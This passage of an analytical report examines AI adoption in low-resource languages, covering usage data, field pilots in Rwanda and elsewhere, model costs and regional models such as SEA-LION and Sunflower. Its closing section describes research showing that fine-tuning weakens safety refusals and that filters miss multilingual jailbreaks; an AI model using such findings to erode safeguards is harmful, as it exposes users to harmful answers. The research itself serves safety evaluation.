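
A score of 65 may not be the point at which a model becomes good enough to use, because the threshold comes from a smoothed curve through at most 29 points. The scores are also averages over 15 models, and Copilot's own scores may differ.

The sampling may also exaggerate the pattern. Because the sample included at most 250 users per country, a language spoken mainly in one country could not have many more than 250 users. If 40% of the sample, or about 22,000 people, wrote mainly in English, Japanese would have only about 1% as many users as English even if every sampled user in Japan wrote in Japanese. Spanish and French, which models handle well, are official languages in many countries and could reach much higher totals.

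The low use of Arabic is harder to explain this way. Arabic is an official language in more than 20 countries, which could have supplied about 5,000 users in this example, or over 20% of the English total. Yet Arabic use was less than 1% of English use. Most Arabic speakers on Copilot seem to have written in another language, though the program may also have classified some of their messages under separate dialects.

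Schoolwork may also explain why so many chats are in English. In two-thirds of countries, most regular Copilot users used it mainly for schoolwork, and this use was more common in poorer countries (correlation with income: −0.64). Secondary schools in Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda teach in English, so a student there would probably type an essay question in English even if the model were fluent in Yoruba or Luganda.

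The study is descriptive, as Daepp and Slaughter say, so it cannot show that poor performance caused people to avoid a language. It also records how people responded to 2024 models, which were much worse in African languages than the best models of late 2026.

### Reasons for choosing English

In *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024), students explained which language they preferred for asking AI for programming help. Several chose English because the model did badly in their own language. One found it difficult to convey information to ChatGPT in Arabic. Others were used to programming in English. But some preferred their own language because they could express ideas more accurately and worry less about grammar, so writing in English has disadvantages even for people who can do it.

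The language of a chatbot's first message may also affect which language people use. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied students in Curaçao and Aruba who use four languages in daily life. The researchers expected them to switch languages often when talking to a chatbot, but the students mostly used English. They had been told they could reply in any language, but the chatbot opened in English, and people tend to adopt the language of whoever they are talking to. The study did not vary the opening language, so its results don't show how strong this effect was.

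The effect of a better Swahili model depends on why people write in English. If they avoid Swahili because the model is bad at it, improving the model should lead them to use Swahili again, though perhaps slowly, since someone who got poor answers in 2024 may not try again. If they write in English out of habit, or because English is the norm at school or in the app, a better model may change little.

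### The shift since 2024

Newer figures from ChatGPT are quite different. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reports that over half of active adult users on individual plans mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Kazakh and Burmese each reached a million users despite being low-resource languages, with little text on the web.

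This conflicts less with the Copilot study than it seems to. OpenAI counts all its users, so Brazil and Mexico have a large effect on the results, whereas the Copilot sample gave Brazil no more weight than Burundi. AI also already worked well in Spanish and Portuguese. The share of Burmese users could have risen because more people in Myanmar started using ChatGPT, without anyone switching from English.

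OpenAI could settle this by publishing the languages used within each country. Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. If a new model were much better in Amharic but no better in French, and Amharic use then rose faster than French use, the improvement would be a likely cause.

### Demand that the records miss

The forecast's first two steps are that poor reliability makes AI less useful, and that low usefulness slows adoption. Switching to English weakens both, because people who can switch get nearly the full benefit of a frontier model without waiting for it to improve in their language. People who can't switch miss that benefit, and a national average can hide this.

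Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 3 million read English well. If 40% of the English readers and 5% of the others use AI, the country has 1.55 million users and an adoption rate of 15.5%, close to the average for the Global South in early 2026. That rate doesn't show that the English readers are eight times as likely to use AI as the others.

The country's chat records would also mislead a developer. The local language is the only option for 70% of adults. But if everyone who reads English writes in it, 77% of users write in English, and the local language looks like a minor concern. The worse a model works in a language, the fewer conversations its developer sees in that language, and the weaker the case for improving it appears.

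*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found a language imbalance in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 that many researchers have used. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Hindi, the language of about 4.8% of internet users, appeared once. A company that divided its effort according to these records would give Hindi less than a twentieth of the effort it would get based on its share of internet users. Because the collection is old and came from a site popular with enthusiasts, companies' own current records are surely less lopsided, but they also leave out people who gave up on chatbots or never tried them.

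For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, up to February 2026. In Pakistan, the most common topic was translation between Urdu and English. Many users there evidently need help with English, which casts doubt on the idea that people who use AI in such countries are comfortable in it.

### Who can switch

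In Africa, people mostly learn English, French and Portuguese at school, and schooling is unequal. Afrobarometer's *Africa Women's Day* (2026) reports that across 38 African countries, 62% of men and 54% of women have at least some secondary education. The gap is wider between urban women (66%) and rural women (39%), and 26% of rural women have no formal schooling. These questions were not about AI, but the answers give a rough idea of who could switch to a European language if a chatbot failed in Hausa or Lingala.

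Women are also less likely to be online. *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026), by the mobile industry's trade association GSMA, puts the gender gap in low- and middle-income countries at 12%, slightly narrower than the year before. OpenAI estimates from first names that women now account for most ChatGPT use worldwide, but use is most heavily male in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, DR Congo and Mali. Several of these countries have wide gaps in women's schooling and internet access, so language could be only a small part of the reason.

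In the ChatGPT histories from Pakistan, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 20% of men's. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited participants through an online platform for paid tasks, so the sample includes nobody who is offline and probably few people with little education.

Estimates of AI use in India depend heavily on whom researchers survey. Head Held High's *Insights into Bharats AI Generation* (2026) surveyed 3,005 people aged 18 to 29 in small towns and semi-rural areas and found that 86% had used ChatGPT. But 60% were still students, and most had reached the end of secondary school or started college. Rutgers University's *Generative AI Adoption Tracker* (2026) added about 600 face-to-face interviews in rural areas to correct for an online panel that was too urban and educated, but it still advises readers to treat its estimates for India as upper bounds.

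Video Volunteers' *Rural India Is Ready For AI, But Is AI?* (2026) reports that brief guided practice was enough to get people using AI for study, work and claiming their rights. It identifies connectivity, devices, literacy and gender norms as the decisive obstacles, and calls for services that people can speak to in their own language. Spoken services make sense even where models write good Hindi, because some people cannot read it.

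### A chatbot in rural Rwanda

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, offered a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp to people in Rwanda who had received about $1,000 each. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) reports 21,169 interactions from 832 people between November 2025 and April 2026, an average of about 25 per person. The total includes voice notes, photos and menu taps as well as written messages, so the number of questions was lower.

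Recipients asked the chatbot in Kinyarwanda how to run a small business, how to avoid being cheated when buying livestock, why a child coughs at night, and what to do about conflict with a spouse. Some trusted it with private matters because it was not a person who might judge them or gossip.

The pilot showed that people were willing to use the service, but without a comparison group it could not show whether they were better off. GiveDirectly found that performance in Kinyarwanda was inconsistent and that voice features were often slow or unreliable. The model also had far more information about Kigali, the capital, than about village markets, and better grammar would not fix that. The charity plans to compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot, and says it will not expand the service unless recipients' economic results improve.

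### Health questions in two languages

The clearest comparison between languages comes from a test of answers that involved no patients. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 Rwandan community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases. Five models answered them, as did local doctors and nurses. Experts then scored 506 sets of answers, 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda, from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including understanding of local conditions.

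The best model in English, Gemini 2 Flash, averaged 4.56. Four of the five models could work in Kinyarwanda, and they scored 0.15 points lower in it on average than in English. The fifth, Meditron-70B, an open-weight medical model, scored 3.99 in English and produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda. The questions differed between the two languages, which could explain a small part of the 0.15-point difference.

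Even in Kinyarwanda, the four models scored higher than the clinicians. Gemini led local doctors by 0.83 points overall, more than five times the average loss from changing language. A health worker deciding whether to use such a tool would compare it with the help available locally, not with the same tool in English. By that standard, a model that is noticeably worse in a low-resource language can still be well worth using. However, the experts seemed to favour long, structured answers, which helped the models against clinicians who wrote briefly.

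The test also left out the hardest part of working by voice. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recorded questions because they were incomplete, inaudible or otherwise unsuitable, and linguists corrected the software's transcripts of the rest. A health worker using an ordinary phone in a noisy clinic would not have this help. A field study in Rwanda, described in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, should show better how these tools work in practice, but it is observational and has no randomly chosen control group.

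### Advice for farmers

Farming services have reached far more people. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) claims over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil for FarmerChat, an app that accepts text, speech and photos of crops. Devex's *AI for agriculture* reports that the app has over 15 languages and dialects, a million downloads and 10 million queries. That averages about ten queries per download, so either most people ask only a few questions or many stop using the app soon after installing it.

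Large numbers like these are weak evidence that farmers benefit. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits another service, Virtual Agronomist, with profit gains of "up to 4.7 times", a figure that describes the most successful cases. Farmers who sign up may also have already been planning to invest.

Two randomised trials of FarmerChat, both listed in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry, should provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025) runs in Kenya until March 2027 and measures farming practices, yields and household income over two growing seasons. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages in the Oromia region and ends in January 2028, by which time the models will have changed several times.

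A much smaller trial, already finished, tested *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a WhatsApp chatbot named after the Urdu for "farmer's friend". It turns readings from soil sensors into advice, such as a warning to water cotton by the next evening. At each site, researchers observed farmers for 15 days, gave them a dashboard of sensor readings for the next 15, and replaced it with the chatbot for the final 15. Farmers had mostly stopped looking at the dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot almost daily.

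Each farmer served as their own comparison, which is useful in a small trial. But the chatbot differed from the dashboard in several ways at once. It explained the readings in the farmer's language, sent alerts unprompted and worked through an app farmers already used. Farmers also got the chatbot last, after a month to get used to the project, and 15 days is too short to tell lasting use from novelty.

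### Phones, money and staff

*Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), a report by Akash Kapur and Gillian Rosenberg for the US think tank New America, argues that adoption in the Global South depends more on fitting AI into existing institutions and routines than on a model's capability. It draws on interviews, surveys and case studies. This is a useful caution against judging a country's prospects by models' test scores. But such evidence can show that many things went wrong without showing how much each mattered. It may also understate the importance of language, because teams tend to launch services only in languages where the model already works tolerably well. Kapur and Rosenberg also find that adoption gaps tend to compound for groups that are already excluded, particularly women.

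*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) found that WhatsApp worked well for younger farmers and those used to digital tools, but that phone lines were indispensable for reaching many women and older people. Even on a suitable channel, software that handled everyday Hindi made mistakes with expressions that are common in farming but rare elsewhere.

Offering one local language can also leave out speakers of others. A Malawian health chatbot built during the Covid-19 pandemic offered only Chichewa and English. *Prospective Acceptability and Usability of a WhatsApp Chatbot for Epidemic Response* reports that this limited access for people who speak neither.

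Farmers may be unable to afford to follow even good advice. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a Kenyan farmer who asks an app in Kikuyu about her maize, sends a photo and learns that the crop has fall armyworm, a destructive pest. She still has to pay for the treatment. Farmers who find they can rarely act on the answers may stop asking, even if the app's Kikuyu is fluent.

Human oversight can cost more than the AI itself. Rutunda and colleagues put the price of an answer in Kinyarwanda at $0.0044, about a quarter more than in English because it uses more tokens. If Rwanda's 60,000 or so community health workers each asked one question every working day, the answers would cost about $66,000 a year. Having an expert check each answer would cost over $13 million, even at a tenth of what the study paid its evaluators. GiveDirectly also relies on call-centre staff to watch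 for signs that a user is in danger. A ministry that cut back on checking to save money would have to rely more heavily on the model in the language that outsiders have tested least.

### Testing language on its own

None of these field trials varied language alone. The Kenyan and Ethiopian trials will show FarmerChat's overall effect on a village, but they won't show whether better Swahili or Oromo would increase it. Rutunda and colleagues did compare two languages, but they measured answer quality, not whether people would use the AI again.

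A service that already has users could run a direct test fairly cheaply. When a model with better Kinyarwanda became available, the service could give it to a random half of users first and keep the phones, the channel and the instructions the same. Nobody would get a worse service than before. To isolate the effect of language, the new model would have to be about as good as the old one in English. Otherwise, its general improvement could explain the result.

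If 50% of people using the new model and 40% of those using the old one were still active after three months, a trial with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GiveDirectly's pilot had 832 users, enough for a trial of this size.

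## Market evidence: which models serve poorly covered languages

The third step of the forecast is that other models fill the gap where frontier models work badly. Developers usually build these by further training an open-weight model from a large American or Chinese company on local text. The computing for this is cheap, but developers rarely publish how many people use the resulting models. In the most direct comparison from 2026, the best-known regional model performed much worse than frontier models in low-resource languages.

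### Four ways to be served

A Khmer speaker can use a frontier model in Khmer or in English, either writing the English themselves or using translation software. They can also use a general open-weight model such as Gemma or Kimi, or one that a developer has adapted for Khmer.

| Option | Cost | Quality | Privacy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in the local language | Fee per token, with more tokens than in English | Usually the best in well-tested languages | The company receives the questions | The company can change or withdraw the model |
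| Frontier model through English | Low if the user writes English, higher if software translates | Better for reasoning, weaker on local knowledge | The company receives the questions | The company can change or withdraw the model |
| General open-weight model | Fee per token, or the cost of a server | Months behind the frontier, and very uneven between languages | Questions can stay on a local server | The user can keep and alter it |
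| Locally adapted model | As above, plus the cost of adapting it | Depends on the original model and the language | Questions can stay on a local server | The developer also chooses the local training text |

Open weights protect privacy only if a local organisation runs the model itself. Someone who uses Kimi through the website of its Chinese developer, Moonshot, still sends their questions to a foreign company. Altering a model through further training can also weaken its safeguards.

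Whether English or Khmer works better depends on the question. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, a Google Research test in 12 Southeast Asian languages, found that models reasoned and summarised better when they worked through English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers about 80 models, found that English has a drawback for local knowledge. For example, a model might lose 10 points on general questions when it switches from English to Greek, but only 4 points on questions about Greece. English still scores higher, but the smaller loss shows that Greek helps the model retrieve facts about Greece. The study found this pattern in nearly all the models and places it tested.

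Which company's model performs best can also depend on the language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average when the questions were in local languages, but another model beat it in 36 of 91 languages. When the questions were in English, GPT-5.5 had the highest average but came first for only 28 of the 91.

### What a million questions cost

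Suppose a service answers a million questions a month. In English, a question takes 100 tokens and an answer 300. The local language needs three times as many, so 300 and 900. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in October 2026. One answer in the local language would therefore cost

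(300 × $2 + 900 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.0096

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, had the same prices, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. Featherless' *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026), a hosting company's listing for a locally adapted Southeast Asian model, gives prices of $1.60 for input and $12 for output, presumably also per million tokens. The last row of the table assumes the service runs that model on two rented graphics processors (GPUs) at $3 an hour each.

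| Option | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, user writes English | 100 | 300 | $3,200 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in the local language | 300 | 900 | $9,600 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, translating into and out of English | 700 | 1,300 | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in the local language | 300 | 900 | $19,200 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro in the local language | 300 | 900 | $9,600 |
| Locally adapted model, hosted | 300 | 900 | $11,280 |
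| Locally adapted model, two rented GPUs | 300 | 900 | $4,380 |

Translating through English costs more than asking directly in the local language, because the model still has to read and write the local language and must also process English. A cheaper translation program would reduce the difference. The example also leaves out the tokens that models use to reason before answering, which can outnumber the tokens in the answer.

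The rented GPUs cost the same regardless of how many questions arrive, so they are cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol only above about 456,000 questions a month. At GPT-6.1 Sol's $0.0096 per question, the 21,169 interactions in GiveDirectly's six-month Rwandan pilot would have cost roughly $200. A project of that size has little financial reason to run its own model, especially as it would also have to pay someone to maintain the server.

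### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general capability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

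The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka's figures for earlier releases include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so the lag is not obviously shrinking. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

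These indexes measure general capability, and a model can rank very differently on languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested how much meaning survived when models translated text through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.7, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 76.2. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the family that now leads the open-weight rankings, scored 60.1, while Gemma 4 31B, a far smaller model, scored 74.2. A ministry that picked an open-weight model by its general ranking could easily end up with one that handles its own languages poorly.

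The strongest open-weight models are also too large for most local organisations to run. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as the 27-billion-parameter model in the cost example. A clinic or school with one server would need a much smaller model, which would probably be more than three to six months behind.

### SEA-LION in Southeast Asia

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a family of models from AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, a page from IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital development, reports good performance in over 13 of the region's languages. Anyone can download the models, and Featherless lists version 4.5 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

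AI Singapore builds on whichever open-weight model suits it. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) describes a version of its SEA-LION model based on Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3% as much. Ten months later, AI Singapore built *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) on Nemotron 3, a model from the American company NVIDIA. The move to Alibaba was therefore less of a commitment to China than the headline suggests.

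Version 4.8 comes in two sizes, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. AI Singapore first trained each on more text from the region, along with mathematics, code and translations, using 32 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. This stage took 114 hours for the smaller model and 187 hours for the larger one. At $3 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $11,000 and $18,000. Later training, data and staff would cost extra, but a government could pay for the computing with a small research grant.

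On AI Singapore's own test of seven Southeast Asian languages, the smaller model rose from 46.1 to 51.6 and the larger from 49.3 to 63.4. The gains were especially large in Tamil and Burmese. But the developers kept NVIDIA's tokeniser. In Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser, so a model adapted for the region can be expensive to run in some of the region's languages. The added text included no dedicated Filipino material, so any improvement in Filipino came from other languages or general training.

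Figures on use are much harder to find. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* reports over 14,000 downloads of an earlier version. It also reports that 38 million monthly users of GoPay, an Indonesian payment app, "have access to" an assistant called Dira. The access figure doesn't show whether 1% of them (380,000 people) or 30% use Dira in a month. Downloads are no better as a measure of use, because a single download could serve a researcher for an afternoon or a bank with a million customers.

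### Sunflower and InkubaLM in Africa

Frontier companies have little commercial reason to support languages such as Acholi or Lugbara, so local developers have a better chance of competing in them. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 to about 40 languages spoken in Uganda. Much of the text Sunbird needed was not online. The organisation scanned out-of-print books, transcribed over 500 hours of radio talk shows and matched Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse.

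The first stage of training the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about eight hours on eight H200 GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost less than $200, but collecting the text must have cost far more.

When asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, the Sunflower model explained which office to visit, while ChatGPT took the question to be about the distance to a place called Atwero. Akera and colleagues compared the models' translations with professional ones across 31 languages using chrF, which counts matching strings of characters. Sunflower did best in 24 of the languages. It averaged 0.435 on translation into English, compared with 0.408 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.354 for GPT-4o. Its lead is less certain for translation out of English, where it was clearly ahead on chrF but about level with Gemini on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases.

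Sunflower is much weaker at answering knowledge questions than at translating. On a version of MMLU in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, it averaged 41.7%, compared with 64.8% for GPT-4o. A Ugandan service might therefore do best by using Sunflower to translate and a frontier model to answer questions. Sunflower is open source, and its developers use it to give farmers weather forecasts and advice. News reports describe this service but do not include the number of farmers it reaches.

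InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, is about 80 times smaller than the larger Sunflower model and covers five widely spoken African languages. Akera and colleagues found that it scored 25.4% in Swahili on the same knowledge test, no better than guessing. But general knowledge tests are hard for a model this small, and it might still do well at a narrow job such as sorting messages. Lelapa also sells Vulavula, which turns speech into text, translates and answers customers' questions. Shikwambane describes both as suited to places with little computing power, but doesn't say how many people use either.

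### Indian and Arabic models

The Indian government chose the company Sarvam in 2025 to build a national model. In March 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) added Sarvam's two open-weight models, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, to its survey of new releases. Sarvam faces strong competition in India from models such as Claude Fable 5.1, which did well on the test of Indian knowledge described earlier.

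*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) found that local models were no better than frontier models at reflecting local values. On questions for India in Hindi, Airavata, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, scored 0.031 for alignment with people's values, while Claude scored 0.032, GPT-5.4 0.093 and Gemini 0.108. Jais, an Arabic model from the United Arab Emirates, averaged −0.022 in Arabic, where all the frontier models had positive scores. However, the tested version of Jais has only 8 billion parameters, so its size may have hurt its score more than its training did.

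The United Arab Emirates had the world's highest AI adoption rate in early 2026, at 70.1%. Microsoft credits an early national strategy, flexible regulation and public trust in AI, and does not mention Jais, the country's own model. Evidently, a country's own model does not have to be the main reason for very high adoption.

### Chinese models as a base for local ones

Chinese open-weight models have become a common starting point for African developers. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) gives several examples. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an interest in promoting this story, but *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale article on allAfrica, describes much the same pattern.

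Price is the most common reason. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, told Xinhua that he spent about $25,000 on a tool that makes a million paper legal files searchable, and that using Claude would have cost over $1 million, or more than a dollar per file. At the October price of Claude Opus 5.5, a dollar buys 250,000 input tokens, enough for a thick book, so his estimate looks high unless the files are very long or the tool processes each one many times. A smaller Claude model would also have been cheaper. Still, he could save a lot by running an open-weight model himself, and a new company might not be able to build the product without those savings.

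Sunflower's developers also preferred Qwen because, according to allAfrica, it understood Ugandan languages better than the models they tried from Meta and Google. The results in their paper are less clear. Before adaptation, Qwen3-32B beat Gemma 3 27B on BLEU (2.85 to 1.79) but lost on chrF (0.192 to 0.227), and both translated very badly. After adaptation, Sunflower scored 14.38 on BLEU and 0.400 on chrF. How easily a model learns a new language probably mattered more here than its initial ability in it.

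Many companies use Chinese and American models side by side. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance technology company, uses the Chinese model GLM for routine work such as extracting data from claims, and Western models for complex or sensitive cases. Banks like being able to keep customers' records on their own servers, but allAfrica points out that they then depend on foreign suppliers of chips and servers instead.

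A base model can also pass on its developer's political bias. Sunflower gave answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system, and its developers chose a Google model for another project. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that Sunflower's answers attributed the high pay of Ugandan members of parliament to their hard work, while answers from Alibaba's own Qwen models readily mention the public controversy. The bias about Uganda therefore probably came from the adaptation, not the Chinese base model. Adapting a model for a country can change its answers about that country's government, deliberately or by accident.

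### DeepSeek as a free chatbot in Africa

Most people will never adapt a model, but they can use a free chatbot. Microsoft's January 2026 report estimates that use of DeepSeek is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. It puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The shares in Africa are much lower, at 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), an Associated Press story.

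These are shares of a small market. At Uganda's estimated adoption rate of 6.4% in the first half of 2025, a 14% share would be about 0.9% of working-age Ugandans. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and bans its own employees from using it. Microsoft's next report, in May 2026, did not update the shares.

Language quality probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's success. American models handle Russian and Spanish well, yet DeepSeek has its largest shares outside China in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where US services face restrictions. In Africa, DeepSeek has no known advantage in local languages. Akera and colleagues found it the worst of four leading chatbots at translating Ugandan languages into English. In the safety test described earlier, DeepSeek 3.2 also gave off-target answers in African languages far more often than GPT-5.2.

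Microsoft instead points to price and distribution. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and Huawei and other partners have promoted it in Africa through telecoms services. The Associated Press reports that DeepSeek was often the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. ChatGPT also has a free version, so price alone doesn't fully explain the pattern, although DeepSeek gave free users its best model.

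Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. A phone company could estimate the effect of preinstallation by comparing customers in the same city and income group whose phones do and do not have DeepSeek as the default. Microsoft would have difficulty doing this if its market share figures, like its adoption rates, are based on records from Windows computers.

### Are local models losing their advantage?

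Improvements in frontier models may have removed any advantage local models once had. DeepSEA is the most useful test because it gives the same tasks to frontier models, regional models and the open-weight models from which the regional ones were built. Professional translators translated the tests into languages the originals did not cover. The table shows average scores for eight low-resource languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Ilocano. For translation, the score measures errors, so lower is better.

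| Model | Maths | Science | Questions about a text | Summaries | Translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 36.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 34.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 33.2 | 3.5 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 29.7 | 6.1 |
| Sailor 2 20B | 77.6 | 34.3 | 46.1 | 27.2 | 12.6 |

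AI Singapore adapted SEA-LION v4 27B from Gemma 3, and the two models perform almost the same. The closed models perform much better than either. In maths, SEA-LION got 16.2% of the answers wrong, while Gemini got 3.6% wrong. SEA-LION beat a closed model only at answering questions about a text, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost points for paraphrasing when the instructions asked for exact words.

Han, Mishra and colleagues nevertheless call regional training a vital strategy, because SEA-LION matches or slightly beats Gemma on some tasks. Half-point differences are weak support for that claim. Google also makes Gemini and Gemma, so it has an interest in the results, though the low-resource gap between SEA-LION and Claude is nearly as large.

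Adaptation sometimes helps a lot and sometimes hardly at all, and AI Singapore's results for version 4.8 suggest that this depends on how good the base model already is. Gemma 3 was already fairly good at Southeast Asian languages, so further training had less to add. Nemotron 3 started lower on AI Singapore's test and gained up to 14 points. Version 4.8 could be much closer to the frontier than the version Google tested, but DeepSEA's main results do not include it, and the two projects' test scores are not comparable.

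The case for local models is stronger in languages that frontier companies barely support. Sunflower's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from October 2025, and newer Gemini models may have overtaken it. Frontier models have improved greatly in Yoruba and Swahili since then, but those languages have far more speakers and text than Acholi. Repeating Sunbird's translation test on the latest models would show whether they have also improved in Uganda's smaller languages.

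Overall, frontier models beat the tested local models in the 2026 results for languages such as Burmese, Hindi and Arabic. These results do not show that local models are losing an earlier advantage, because no study repeatedly tested the same languages and tasks over time. In some languages, the local models may never have been ahead.

### Why governments build them anyway

Singapore justifies SEA-LION on quality, with IMDA arguing that it gives more accurate and locally suitable answers than global models trained mainly on Western or Chinese data. The DeepSEA results cast doubt on the accuracy claim, at least for the tested version. AI Singapore also builds SEA-LION from American and Chinese models, so it too has learned mostly from Western and Chinese data.

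Access is a better reason to choose open models. SEA-LION's developers present them as a way to avoid relying only on closed ones. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, but a ministry can keep running an open model it has already downloaded. A local copy can also work without a good internet connection. Computer Weekly reports that one version of SEA-LION runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, which suits Southeast Asia's many small companies.

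A general open-weight model offers the same security, so security alone doesn't justify the expense of adapting one. Adapting a model also builds a team that knows how to test and improve models in local languages. Sunbird's volunteers, for example, found that Sunflower sometimes answered Dopadhola speakers in Acholi, a related language with more training text. A foreign company with no Dopadhola speakers might not have noticed. Such a team remains useful even if its model falls behind, because it can switch to a better base model within months, as AI Singapore has done, or check whether a frontier model is good enough to use instead.

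## Experiments on local fine-tuning and its effect on safeguards

Developers adapt an open-weight model to a language by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless. In the few comparisons available, some adapted models are less safe than the originals and others are safer, and safety results in English are a poor guide to results in other languages.

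### Three ways to lose safeguards

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so training that improves its Hausa or its arithmetic also shifts the parameters behind its refusals. If the new examples include no refusals, nothing in the training corrects that shift. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety losses in two small models after fine-tuning on maths problems, though the losses were smaller than after training on harmful material.

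Some models adapted to local languages have never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Companies often publish two versions of a model, one that has only been pretrained and one that has also been trained to follow instructions and decline such requests. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, continued the pretraining of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on about 26 billion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and translations, mostly in 20 African languages, and released the results without instruction training. *OpenSeal* (2026), which presents a Southeast Asian model, urges caution because its models have had no safety training. Anyone who turns such a model into a chatbot has to train it to refuse, which requires examples in the local language.

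The adapted model may also run without a filter. A company that hosts its own model can check every request and answer, but someone who downloads the model gets only the parameters. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 80% of those answers. Users then receive harmful answers to 4% of such requests with the filter and 20% without it. If the filter blocks only half of the harmful answers in the local language, users receive answers to 10% of the requests. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, a widely used filter from Meta, was 9% less successful at stopping harmful prompts and 18% less successful at stopping jailbreaks when the prompts were multilingual.

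### Before and after harmless training

*Lost in Refusal*, by Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), is the most careful test of overwriting. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open-weight model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and had a filter model flag the unsafe answers. The flagged share rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean but by only 0.9 percentage points in English, which could easily be chance. A developer who checked only English would have missed the problem.

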